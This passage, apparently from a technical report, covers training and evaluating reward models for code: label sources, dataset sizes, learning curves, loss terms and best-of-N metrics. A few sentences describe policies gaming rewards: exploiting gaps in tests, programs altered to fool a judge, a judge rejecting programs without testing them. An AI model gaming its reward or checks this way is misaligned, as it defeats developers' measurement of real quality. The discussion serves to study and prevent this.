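Contest standings are a poor source of labels even when the scores behind them are good. In the delivery problem, contestants with equal scores rank by when they submitted, so one program can rank above another that performed equally well. AtCoder also converts each contestant's rank into a performance figure and combines these figures into a rating of overall skill. Like the ICPC's penalty minutes, these measures describe the contestant. They can't be used to determine which of two programs is better, because a highly rated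 contestant can still submit a bad program.

### Pass-or-fail labels and graded quality

Rankings contain more information than pass-or-fail labels, and an early experiment suggests that reward models gain more from them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to train a language model to recognise good answers. In *imitation learning*, the model sees only good answers and learns to make them more probable, then ranks new answers by the probability it assigns them. In *preference modelling*, the model learns a score from pairs of better and worse answers, with the same loss as a reward model.

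Preference modelling did much better than imitation on tasks where quality lies on a scale, such as choosing the better of two summaries, and about as well on tasks with only right and wrong answers.

For code, one of the right-or-wrong tasks, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests from public GitHub repositories. They discarded the original code, had language models write eight new versions of each function, and paired versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. Both programs in a pair came from language models, so human authorship could not be a clue. For evaluation, the researchers generated 100 programs for each test function and measured how often the top-ranked program was correct. By this measure, the preference model was hardly better than a model trained by imitation.

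Askell and colleagues note that the imitation baseline was unusually strong because their code models had already trained on a lot of similar Python. They contrast this with a study of mathematics problems that used thousands of times less data and found a clearer benefit from training models to tell right answers from wrong ones. The functions also came from ordinary repositories rather than contests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against training on strict pass labels, especially since CodeScaler has shown gains from them.

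The 2021 result is also weak evidence for ranking programs by pass ratio. People judged the summaries to differ in quality, whereas a difference in pass ratio may only reflect which tests someone happened to write. Running time on large inputs and scores from optimisation contests are closer to the graded data that helped in 2021. But even with graded data, when the researchers trained a preference model on one large dataset before adapting it to another, converting the first dataset's rankings into good-or-bad labels usually worked better than keeping them. They suspect that the model otherwise had to unlearn the first ranking before it could learn the second.

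## How many problems and pairs are needed

A developer with reliable tests can easily produce many pairs from a few problems. The number of problems matters as well as the number of pairs, because a reward model has to score programs for problems outside its training data.

### AceCoder's yield

Zeng and colleagues started AceCoder with 124,006 questions and kept 87,149 after filtering the tests. They sampled 16 programs for each remaining question, about 1.39 million in all. Each question has 15.9 tests on average, so checking these programs takes about 22 million test runs. Only 46,618 questions produced a pair that met the project's rules. These questions produced 307,509 pairs, an average of 6.6 each.

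The paper reports that 37.34% of the total questions were usable, close to the 37.6% calculated from the original 124,006. At 37.6%, a developer starting from raw questions, as Zeng and colleagues did, would need about 53,200 to get 20,000 usable problems. Of the questions that survived filtering, 53.5% were usable. That rate is the better guide for a developer whose problems already have tests, who would need about 37,400 of them to get the same number.

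Contest archives may be too small to match AceCoder. *HARDTESTGEN* produced tests for 26,600 problems, which would leave about 14,000 usable ones if the same share were usable as in AceCoder. But that share depends on how hard the problems are for the policy and how many programs it writes for each one. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 56% chance of failing at least once in 16 attempts, and a 96% chance in 64.

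### Why pairs from one problem overlap

Suppose a policy writes 16 programs for a problem, and 8 pass every test. Under strict pass labels, pairing each passing program with each failing one gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, but these come from only 16 test verdicts. Each program appears in eight pairs, so if one of the passing programs is wrong, eight pairs are faulty.

If the policy writes 32 programs and half of them pass, the number of pairs rises to 256, and there is still only one problem. In general, if each of *n* programs has an independent chance *p* of passing, the average number of pairs is:

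n × (n − 1) × p × (1 − p)

With 16 programs per problem, a problem that the policy solves half the time gives 60 pairs on average, and one that it solves 95% of the time gives about 11. Training on every pair therefore gives the first problem more than five times as much weight as the second. A limit on pairs per problem, like the limit of four in the smaller version of PIE, prevents this.

Extra pairs from the same problem still help somewhat, because another failed program may contain a different mistake. But they share a problem statement, a test suite and often an algorithm. If the test suite has no large inputs, every pair from that problem misses failures that occur only on large inputs. A hundred pairs about shortest paths contain little information about text processing. A pair from a new problem is therefore usually more useful than another pair from an old one, although neither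 AceCoder nor CodeScaler measured how much more.

### The cost of human labels

The three developers who labelled each pair in CodePrefBench spent a combined 23.4 minutes on it. At that rate, 300,000 pairs would take 117,000 hours, or about 58 working years of 2,000 hours each. At the same minimum wage, the labels would cost $1.83 million.

This overstates what a careful buyer would spend, because pairs from the same problem overlap heavily. Judging one pair for each of AceCoder's 46,618 usable questions would take about 18,200 hours, or nine working years, and cost about $284,000. Using one annotator per pair would cut both to a third but remove the majority vote. Contest programs would probably take longer to judge than the short Python exercises in CodePrefBench.

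For comparison, the model calls in *HARDTESTGEN* cost $0.23 per problem. At that price, tests for 87,149 problems would cost about $20,000, plus the computing time to write and run the programs. Even several times that amount would be well below the human figure.

### Training on cheap preferences first

A developer with few reliable pairs can first train the reward model on a much larger set that is easier to collect. Askell and colleagues called this *preference model pre-training*. This stage comes between a language model's ordinary training on text and training on the pairs that matter most. Their first stage used millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. The second stage typically used thousands or tens of thousands of pairs for a particular task.

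The researchers converted the first stage's rankings into good-or-bad labels by turning each "A is better than B" into two pairs. In one, text A labeled "good" ranks above text A labeled "bad". In the other, text B labeled "bad" ranks above text B labeled "good". Pre-training on these pairs instead of the original rankings raised average accuracy on the final tasks by 5 percentage points when the second stage had 500 pairs and by 2 points when it had 5,000.

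Those gains come from changing the form of the first-stage data, so they don't measure the benefit of having a first stage. That benefit shrank as the second stage grew, and with 500 pairs it was significant only for models with more than about a billion parameters. The final tasks included summaries, everyday reasoning and moral judgements, but no code.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CodePMP*, built the first stage from code. They had a language model describe programs from GitHub, then had two other models, with 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, write a program from each description. They always labeled the larger model's program as the better one. This produced a dataset of 28 million files without running any tests.

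Many of these labels must be wrong. Suppose the larger model writes a correct program 60% of the time and the smaller one 40% of the time, independently. Only the larger model would be right in 36% of pairs, and only the smaller one in 16%. In the other 48%, both would be right or both wrong. The label would therefore be right in 69% of the pairs with exactly one correct program. A reward model could also lower its loss by learning to recognise which model wrote each program, the same shortcut that arises when people write all the correct programs.

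After the first stage, a 7-billion-parameter reward model needed only 500 examples from the target task to match one trained on 40,000 without that stage. On pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, the first stage raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 72.3% to 81.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But Yu and colleagues tested the models on mathematics and logic, so the eighty-fold reduction in examples may not carry over to contest programs.

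Paul and colleagues trained their Themis models first on more than 110,000 general preferences, including some about code, and then on more than 350,000 code pairs. Skipping the first stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on their benchmark from 87.2% to 85.1%. (Both versions in this comparison lacked some extra loss terms that the final model used.) Accuracy fell by 3 points on correctness and 2 on readability, but hardly changed on speed or memory. General preferences can therefore help even when a developer already has hundreds of thousands of code pairs.

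### How much data other projects used

CodeScaler's own training used far less data than AceCoder's, but it started from a general reward model that had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, selected from a collection of 40 million. That model is one of several that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. To train CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues started with 24,000 problems and obtained 52,574 pairs of attempts at the same problem, about 2.2 per problem. The mismatched pairs bring the total to roughly 70,000.

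The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on the correctness pairs in the Themis benchmark.

| Reward model | General preference pairs | Code pairs added afterwards | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | None | 307,509 | 82.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | None | 87.3% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 26 million | 52,574, plus mismatched pairs | 87.4% |
| Themis-RM 8B | Over 110,000 | Over 350,000 | 91.8% |

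These scores are not a fair comparison of the datasets. AceCodeRM starts from an older language model than the other three. Themis has an advantage because its training data and the benchmark come partly from the same kinds of source, although their GitHub changes come from different repositories.

Comparing Skywork with CodeScaler is more informative, because CodeScaler was trained from Skywork. Training on CodeScaler's contest pairs raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on this benchmark, but from 73.6% to 76.9% on the code section of RM-Bench. Zhu and colleagues also used each model as the reward for training a policy, with the same checks on the code's format and syntax. The policy averaged 32.0% on four benchmarks with Skywork and 38.6% with CodeScaler.

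The same 50,000 or so pairs therefore helped very little for one purpose and a great deal for another. One likely reason is that people wrote most of the programs in the Themis correctness pairs, whereas CodeScaler's training programs came from the language model that Zhu and colleagues then trained as the policy.

About 50,000 pairs from 24,000 well-tested problems is a reasonable first target for a developer who starts from a strong general reward model and wants to train a similar policy. Zeng and colleagues started from an ordinary language model and used about six times as many pairs. Neither number is known to be a minimum, because neither project reported results for a smaller dataset.

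### Problems for training the policy

The problems used to train a policy are counted separately. A reward model can score programs without tests, so this set can grow without new labels.

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write 20,000 new problems based on concepts from TACO. They added these to the 24,000 DeepCoder problems and trained a new policy on all 44,000, with the unchanged CodeScaler supplying the reward.

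| Benchmark | Before training | 24,000 problems | 44,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 13.75 | 24.80 | 25.76 |
| CodeContests | 19.03 | 33.94 | 33.63 |
| MBPP | 61.70 | 75.90 | 76.81 |
| Codeforces | 5.35 | 19.61 | 22.18 |
| Average | 24.96 | 38.56 | 39.60 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.64 points is the difference between the policy trained with the larger set and the untrained policy. The first 24,000 problems account for 13.60 of those points, and the other 20,000 add about one, mostly on Codeforces.

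Adding problems did not help when the reward model was weaker. With AceCodeRM as the reward, the policy averaged 33.19 after training on 24,000 problems and 32.43 after training on 44,000. The added problems gave the policy more chances to learn from the reward model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

Policy training often uses fewer problems than are available. Zeng and colleagues kept only a quarter of AceCode-87K for this stage, about 22,000 questions, choosing those with low average pass ratios and varied results. DeepSeek used about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts to train its 2024 coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with reinforcement learning. Neither figure is an estimate of how many preference pairs a reward model needs.

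### Published learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grows. The usual formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it, is a power law with a floor:

loss = L∞ + A × D^(−α)

Here *D* is the amount of data, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *A* and α are positive numbers estimated from experiments. If α is 0.3, doubling the data removes about 19% of the loss above L∞, and halving that excess takes about ten times as much data.

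Part of the floor comes from wrong labels. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) explains that random noise in the data keeps the loss above zero however much data there is. For preference pairs, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. If 5% of labels are backwards at random, the best possible reward model gives each labelled winner a probability of 0.95, and its average loss is:

−0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

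Adding more pairs cannot reduce the loss below 0.20 on data with the same errors, but better tests lower this minimum.

#### Curves for general preferences

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula for accuracy on human judgements of helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the size of the dataset. Doubling the data adds about one percentage point if the logarithm is natural, and about half a point if it is base 10. The formula fits only the helpfulness data. Results on another set of preferences looked quite different, with a sharp change between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The 72% level also reflects how often people disagree, so it is a poor guide to pairs where one program is plainly wrong.

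*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest published scaling curves. The team trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labeled by users' votes. At every model size, the loss on answers with deliberate flaws fell as a power law as the data grew. On questions with a right answer, including two sets of coding exercises, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. There was no clear trend on matters of taste.

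These curves were not always smooth. After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped, which a forecast based on the earlier data would have missed.

The source of the pairs mattered too. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the model scored 84.4% with pairs from Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. If doubling the data adds about a point, choosing a better source can raise the score as much as many doublings would.

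#### Curves for code

CodePMP's results kept improving as its first stage used more code pairs. Yu and colleagues measured these results, like the paper's others, on mathematics and logic. The main experiments with AceCoder, CodeScaler and Themis don't plot how well a reward model judges contest programs against the number of contest pairs or problems.

In Themis, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 85.3% on the benchmark with 50,000 code pairs in all eight of its programming languages, and 89.8% with the full set of over 350,000. Even if the two runs differed only in the number of pairs, two results are not enough to predict accuracy with a larger set. A power law through them predicts 93.3% with 3.5 million pairs if the error can eventually fall to zero, but only 90.8% if it can never fall below 9%.

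With the total held at 50,000 pairs, the mix of languages made a larger difference. A model trained only on Python scored 78.6% on the whole benchmark, compared with 85.3% for one trained on the mixture. On the benchmark's Python programs, however, the Python-only model scored 86.0% and the mixed one 85.2%. A developer who needs to score only Python programs would therefore gain little from adding 50,000 pairs in other languages.

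### Measuring a learning curve on contest data

Because the published curves come from other kinds of data, a developer should measure a new one before paying for a large dataset:

1. Set aside whole problems for evaluation, after merging duplicates. Use programs from the policy that the reward model will judge, and label them with the strongest tests available. If the evaluation tests have the same gaps as the training tests, the reward model can appear to improve while it learns to prefer programs that exploit those gaps.

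2. Divide the remaining problems into nested sets, for example a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them. Each set should contain the whole of the next smaller one. Keep the same limit on pairs per problem throughout.

3. Train a separate reward model on each set, always from the same starting model. Use another small group of problems to decide when to stop each run, since a setting that suits the full set may be wrong for a sixteenth of it. Repeat the smallest runs with different random selections of problems.

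4. Calculate accuracy for each evaluation problem, then average over problems. Otherwise, a few problems with many pairs will dominate the result. Also measure best-of-N with the same programs, because higher accuracy on pairs does not always lead to better choices.

5. Fit the curve without the largest run and use it to predict that run's result. If the prediction is wrong by more than the measurement error, don't use the curve to plan a larger dataset.

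6. Compare new problems with extra pairs. For instance, train one model on 10,000 problems with four pairs each and another on 40,000 problems with one pair each. Both see 40,000 pairs, so the difference shows what the additional problems are worth.

Training AceCodeRM-7B on all its pairs took 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, four smaller runs on a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the pairs would take another 22.5 hours in total.

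The evaluation set needs to be large because the gains from more data may be small. Suppose accuracy varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average over 500 problems then has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, too wide to detect a one-point gain reliably. With 4,000 problems, the margin is about 0.9 points. Testing every reward model on the same problems also helps. A problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so part of the variation cancels out when the models are compared.

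If the curve is still rising, the developer can choose new problems that resemble the ones the reward model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues did something similar for Skywork-Reward-V2. For each pair in a human-checked set, they retrieved similar pairs from a large pool, based on the probability *p* that their current reward model gave the labelled winner. If *p* was 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, so a pair with *p* = 0.9 brought in only one. Language models then checked the labels of the new pairs, whereas a developer with contest problems can run the tests. If the problems that guide this search are also used for evaluation, the final score will be too high.

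## Training the reward model and testing it before use

Once developers have enough labelled pairs, they must choose a network to train on them, then test how well it scores programs it was not trained on. Most code reward models share one basic design, and the choice of starting model affects the result more than small changes to that design.

### One number from a code model

A language model reads text from left to right in small pieces called tokens and computes a list of a few thousand numbers for each. The list for the last token depends on everything before it, so it can represent the problem and the program together. For AceCodeRM-7B, Zeng and colleagues took this list from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and added a *linear head*, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the program's score.

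They trained the head and all the language model's parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss. They made one pass through the 307,509 pairs in batches of 128, for about 2,400 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose to 0.00001 over the first tenth of the run and then fell gradually.

The reward model's performance depended heavily on the model it was trained from. Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another from the Qwen coding model, then used each to choose among 16 programs written by Llama. The average benchmark result was 41.6 with the Llama-based reward model and 47.7 with the Qwen-based one. Llama's single most likely program already scored 40.9, so the Llama-based reward model added almost nothing. On programs written by Qwen, the Llama-based reward model lowered the result from 55.2 to 54.0, while the Qwen-based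 one raised it to 57.6.

The researchers credit the much larger amount of code in Qwen's pre-training. The training programs may also have differed, because the researchers usually sampled them from whichever model they were turning into a reward model.

### Alternatives to scores learned from pairs

A classifier estimates the probability *p* that a program passes every test. Its loss is −ln *p* for a correct program and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. It can learn from problems where the sampled programs all passed or all failed, which provide no pairs of correct and wrong programs for training a Bradley-Terry model. If the classifier gives the best of 64 programs only a 5% chance of being correct, the developer can draw more programs or report a failure. A Bradley-Terry score can't be used this way because it only compares programs written for the same problem.

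A classifier can do well by estimating how hard the problem is instead of whether the program is correct. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of its attempts at an easy problem and 10% of its attempts at a hard one. A classifier that gives 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one will be right 90% of the time, yet it can only guess which of two attempts at the same problem is better. Training on pairs removes this shortcut because both programs in a pair address the same problem.

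Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained a reward model to judge unit tests instead of contest programs. Without running any code, it predicts whether a new test will run successfully, cover more lines of code and catch more deliberately inserted bugs. Its average F1 score was 0.69. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds, so it depends on how common those cases are. About two-thirds of the tests in the dataset run correctly, so always answering "yes" when predicting whether a test will run successfully would give an F1 of 0.80 for that prediction.

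Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) mix the two approaches in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*. They treat a score between 0 and 1 as the probability that a program passes all its tests, but train on pairs of programs. The pair loss doesn't turn scores into probabilities of passing. Also, if the scores stay between 0 and 1, they can differ by at most 1, so the loss on a pair can't fall below 0.31.

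*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training a reward model on pairs with training it on numerical scores, although its reward model judges the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. On 219 pairs of reasoning about LiveCodeBench problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 62.6% of the time when trained on pairs and 57.7% when trained on scores. That gap is only about 11 pairs, but it was similar for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 57.9% against 51.0%.

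#### Judges that compare programs or reason in text

A network can also read both programs at once and focus on the lines where they differ. Its choice may then depend on the order of the programs, as happened in CodeJudgeBench. Paul and colleagues add that its preferences may not form a ranking, because the network can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparing every pair among 64 programs takes 2,016 comparisons, or 4,032 if the network sees each pair in both orders, while a model that scores programs one at a time needs only 64 readings.

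*Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) describes a judge that reads several programs together, may reason in writing, and then ranks them. Its training reward is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that it ranks in the right order. With two correct and two wrong programs, the ranking "correct, wrong, correct, wrong" puts three of the four pairs in the right order, for a reward of 0.75. The order among the wrong programs doesn't affect the reward, just as strict pass labels treat all wrong programs the same.

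Judges that write a separate score for each program often do badly. Paul and colleagues tested them on pairs of programs that differ in correctness. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right on 52.9% of pairs, and LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, was right on 39.1%. The researchers blame the coarseness of the scores. LMUnit's result is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that tied scores counted as errors.

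Stronger models are much better at judging single programs. Deng and colleagues gave language models one program at a time from their 2026 olympiad set. Claude Opus 4.8, which could only read the code, correctly judged 94.8% of programs for the easier problems and 82.4% for the harder ones. The most accurate model on the harder problems reached 90.8%. Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so rejecting every program would score about 67%.

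The researchers changed the reward for Arbiter, their own judge that can run code, to stop it from rejecting programs without testing them. After the change, a correct rejection by itself earned 0.05. It earned the full 1.00 only if Arbiter also supplied a legal input that broke the program and named the right type of failure. Arbiter's accuracy rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4% after it.

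However, Arbiter's answers are long, with a median length between about 13,000 and 17,000 tokens in one comparison during training. A reward model processes each program once and generates no text, so it needs far less compute when a training run has millions of programs to score.

Orlanski and colleagues considered another kind of reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. They decided against it because labels for single steps are expensive and the model has to run once per step. Contest results provide labels only for the finished program.

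### Two extra terms in the loss

For their Themis models, Paul and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry loss and added two terms. If *s*₁ is the score of the better program and *s*₂ the score of the worse one, the loss for a pair is:

loss = −ln sigmoid(*s*₁ − *s*₂) − λ × ln P(better program) + μ × (*s*₁ + *s*₂)²

P(better program) is the probability that the network, used as an ordinary language model, would write the better program. This term preserves the network's ability to write good code while it learns to score programs. The researchers wanted to stop the reward model from fitting too closely to their pairs, most of which they had collected in advance instead of sampling from a policy in training. In the main training stage, λ was 0.25.

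The last term keeps scores near zero, with μ set to 0.001. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 add 0.009 to the loss. Scores of 102 and 101 add 41.2, although the Bradley-Terry term treats the two cases as identical. Paul and colleagues included it because scores far outside a reward model's normal range are unreliable. (Their printed formula gives this term the opposite sign, which would push scores away from zero.)

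The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 91.8% of correctness pairs with both terms and 89.4% without them. The researchers removed both terms together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Setting μ to 0.1 or 0.5 squeezed the scores together and lowered accuracy, especially when the model had to rank many programs.

### From pairwise accuracy to the best of many programs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better program gets the higher score. Zhu and colleagues report 87.9% for CodeScaler, with an average score of 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for incorrect ones. They also tested it on groups of programs for the same problem. The highest-scoring program was correct in 79.8% of the groups, a measure called *top-1 accuracy*.

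Both figures come from programs that a policy wrote for CodeScaler's own training problems, so they may overstate the reward model's accuracy on new problems. The top-1 figure also depends on how often the policy's programs are correct. If 70% of them were correct, choosing at random would score 70%. And if the two programs in a test pair can come from different problems, a reward model can get a higher pairwise accuracy just by scoring programs for easy problems higher.

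A high pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice from a large group. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong programs follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give a pairwise accuracy of 88%. If only one of 8 programs is correct, it gets the highest score about 61% of the time. If only one of 64 is correct, this falls to about 27%, because more wrong programs might get an unusually high score.

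Best-of-N results measure the choice directly, but they need two reference points. One is the result without a reward model, usually from the policy's single most likely program, which researchers call the *greedy* result. The other is the result of a perfect choice, which succeeds whenever at least one of the N programs is correct. The share of the possible gain that a reward model captures is then:

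(result with reward model − greedy result) / (perfect choice − greedy result)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and AceCodeRM-7B, this is (49.3 − 40.9) / (72.3 − 40.9), or 27%. The table gives Zeng and colleagues' average benchmark results for three policies with 64 programs per problem.

| Policy | Greedy | Perfect choice | AceCodeRM-7B | Share of gain | AceCodeRM-32B | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
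| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 60.3 | 38.6 | 39% | 41.7 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 72.3 | 49.3 | 27% | 49.8 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 78.9 | 57.8 | 11% | 59.2 | 17% |

The share falls as the policy gets stronger, even though AceCodeRM-7B was trained on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. A strong policy's greedy program is hard to improve on, and its wrong programs are probably harder to detect.

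The reward model's effect also varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. With Qwen as the policy, AceCodeRM-7B lowered the result on HumanEval's short exercises from 91.5 to 90.9. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the result from 34.2 to 40.1. The highest possible result was 57.4, so this was 25% of the possible gain.

AceCodeRM-7B captures 27% of the gain measured from the greedy result, but 36% measured from the average of Llama's 64 sampled programs. That average was only 36.4, because random sampling often produces worse programs than the greedy one. Zeng and colleagues count a reward model as effective only if it beats the greedy result. This is the fairer test because a developer can always use the greedy program.

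A developer doesn't have to draw new programs for every value of N. Orlanski and colleagues rank *n* programs for a problem once, then calculate how often the highest-ranked program in a random group of *k* would be correct. The program at rank *i* comes first in this share of the groups:

C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The best-of-*k* result is the sum of the correct programs' shares. Suppose four programs, ranked from highest to lowest, are wrong, correct, correct and wrong. Of the six possible groups of two, the first program ranks highest in three, the second in two and the third in one. The best-of-2 result is therefore (2 + 1) / 6, or 50%.

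### Do the measures agree?

Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler in three sizes and compared it with two other reward models. The table shows three averages for each model: the result when it chose the best of eight programs, its score on RM-Bench (which covers chat, mathematics and safety as well as code), and the result of a policy trained by reinforcement learning with it as the reward.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench | Policy after training |
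|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.2 | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.8 | 82.9 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.2 | 84.1 | 38.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 81.5 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.5 | 72.2 | 33.2 |

Larger versions of CodeScaler did better on all three measures, but the measures did not rank different families of reward model in the same order. Although Skywork chose better programs than CodeScaler-1.7B and had a higher RM-Bench score, the policy trained with it scored six points lower than the one trained with CodeScaler-1.7B. Adding CodeScaler's format and syntax checks raised the Skywork policy's score to 32.0, still below the 35.4 reached with CodeScaler-1.7B.

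Small differences in this table mean little. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on label rules gives CodeScaler-8B a best-of-8 average of 42.9, not 44.2.

On RM-Bench's code section, AceCodeRM-32B scored 72.1% and AceCodeRM-7B 66.9%, both below Skywork and CodeScaler-8B. Training Skywork on code pairs to produce CodeScaler-8B also raised its mathematics score from 75.0% to 79.9% and its chat score from 80.6% to 83.0%, so training on test results did not harm its general performance, at least on this benchmark.

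### Time per problem, and what a few tests add

A reward model needs to offer an advantage over tests that a language model writes for each problem. Zhu and colleagues timed both approaches on 467 Codeforces problems, with eight programs per problem and one A100 GPU. CodeScaler, the reward model, took 0.31 seconds per problem to score the programs. CURE, which writes eight tests for each problem and runs the programs on them, took 3.20 seconds. Neither figure includes the time to write the programs.

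Writing tests took nearly two-thirds of CURE's time. Running them took about 1.1 seconds per problem, so if tests already existed, CodeScaler's speed advantage would shrink from about ten times to three and a half. Zhu and colleagues found that the two methods chose about equally well overall. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) reports results less favourable to reward models. On two sets of short Python exercises, the best language models outperformed them on most measures by writing their own tests.

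A developer can also combine a reward model with a few existing tests. Orlanski and colleagues trained small reward models on up to six pairs from each of 4,700 CodeContests problems, plus some arithmetic problems. They then tried several ways of choosing the best of 64 programs. The table gives their CodeContests results for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model.

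| Method | Problems solved | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most common program | 2.6% | 64,778 |
| Reward model alone | 6.3% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then the reward model | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

The reward model alone did better than choosing the most common program, but running ten tests helped far more. Adding the reward model after the tests gained only one percentage point. The tests removed at least 90% of the programs, leaving fewer for the reward model to score, so the combined method was faster than the reward model alone.

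Running a single test first raised the reward model's result from 6.3% to 16.9%, so many of its first choices must have failed that test. Orlanski and colleagues found that it often gave high scores to programs with small errors, sometimes of a single character, that left the overall structure intact. Larger reward models may make fewer such mistakes, but when a problem includes even one or two worked examples, it makes sense to run the programs on them before using a reward model.

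### Results on Themis-CodeRewardBench

Paul and colleagues built Themis-CodeRewardBench from 8,866 pairs in eight programming languages. Of these, 4,781 test correctness, and the rest cover efficiency, readability and security. The correctness pairs come from six sources, and two-thirds of them are contest programs or solutions to LeetCode problems.

| Source of pairs | Pairs | Themis-RM 32B | CodeScaler-8B | Skywork-V2-8B | AceCodeRM-7B |
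|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RunBugRun (contest repairs) | 2,433 | 92.0% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 80.7% |
| GitHub commits | 825 | 93.2% | 75.9% | 77.5% | 65.1% |
| DebugEval (LeetCode) | 724 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| HumanEvalPack | 628 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| MDEval | 134 | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Partly correct programs | 37 | 89.2% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 59.5% |
| All correctness pairs | 4,781 | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 82.5% |

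HumanEvalPack, a set of short functions with inserted bugs, no longer distinguishes strong models from weak ones, since even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 94.0%. Paul and colleagues note that older reward-model benchmarks depend heavily on such sets. Fan and colleagues found the same problem in the code section of RewardBench. GPT-4-Turbo, released in 2024, scored 98.1% on that section but 63.7% on their own 219 pairs of reasoning.

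The commit pairs are harder for reward models trained on contests. Each pair consists of a file before and after a programmer fixed a bug in it. Several language models checked that the change had a single purpose, and another wrote a request that either version might answer. CodeScaler's accuracy was about 10 points lower on these pairs than on contest repairs, and AceCodeRM-7B's was about 16 points lower. Some of the drop may be due to wrong labels, since nobody ran tests to confirm that the later version was correct.

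Themis-RM 32B did slightly better on commits than on contest repairs, but its training data included more than 126,000 commit pairs from the same pipeline. Its result is therefore stronger evidence that training on similar data helps than that the model can judge any kind of code.

On the 37 pairs of partly correct programs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so CodeScaler and Skywork may have done no better than chance. A developer needs a much larger set to measure how well a reward model handles such programs.

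#### Ranking many programs and resisting tricks

A reward model that judges pairs accurately can still rank a larger set of programs poorly. Paul and colleagues also gave reward models 40 programs per language for problems from CodeContests+, and measured how well each model placed fully correct programs in its top ten. For Python, CodeScaler-8B scored 96.4 out of 100. Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model that had been slightly more accurate than CodeScaler on the correctness pairs, scored 29.3.

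On pairs of Python programs altered to fool a judge, CodeScaler-8B chose the correct program 75.4% of the time and Skywork-V2-8B only 57.7%, although the two were almost equal on ordinary pairs. This gap may help explain why CodeScaler worked so much better as a training reward, since a policy in training keeps finding new ways to raise its score.

A benchmark result applies only to programs similar to the ones in the benchmark. AceCodeRM-7B was right on 82.5% of the Themis correctness pairs, but neither of the AceCoder models in CodeJudgeBench reached 58%. The wrong programs in CodeJudgeBench came from strong language models, whereas most of those in Themis came from people.

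### A test plan

A developer can find out what a reward model has learned by making the test harder one step at a time.

| Test set | What a fall from the previous row suggests |
|---|---|
| New programs by the training policy, for training problems | This is the starting point |
| Programs by the same policy, for problems outside the training data | The reward model remembers particular problems |
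| Programs for those problems by other language models and by people | It relies on one author's style or usual mistakes |
| Programs by the same authors, for problems newer than any model's training data | Some of the models had already seen the older problems |
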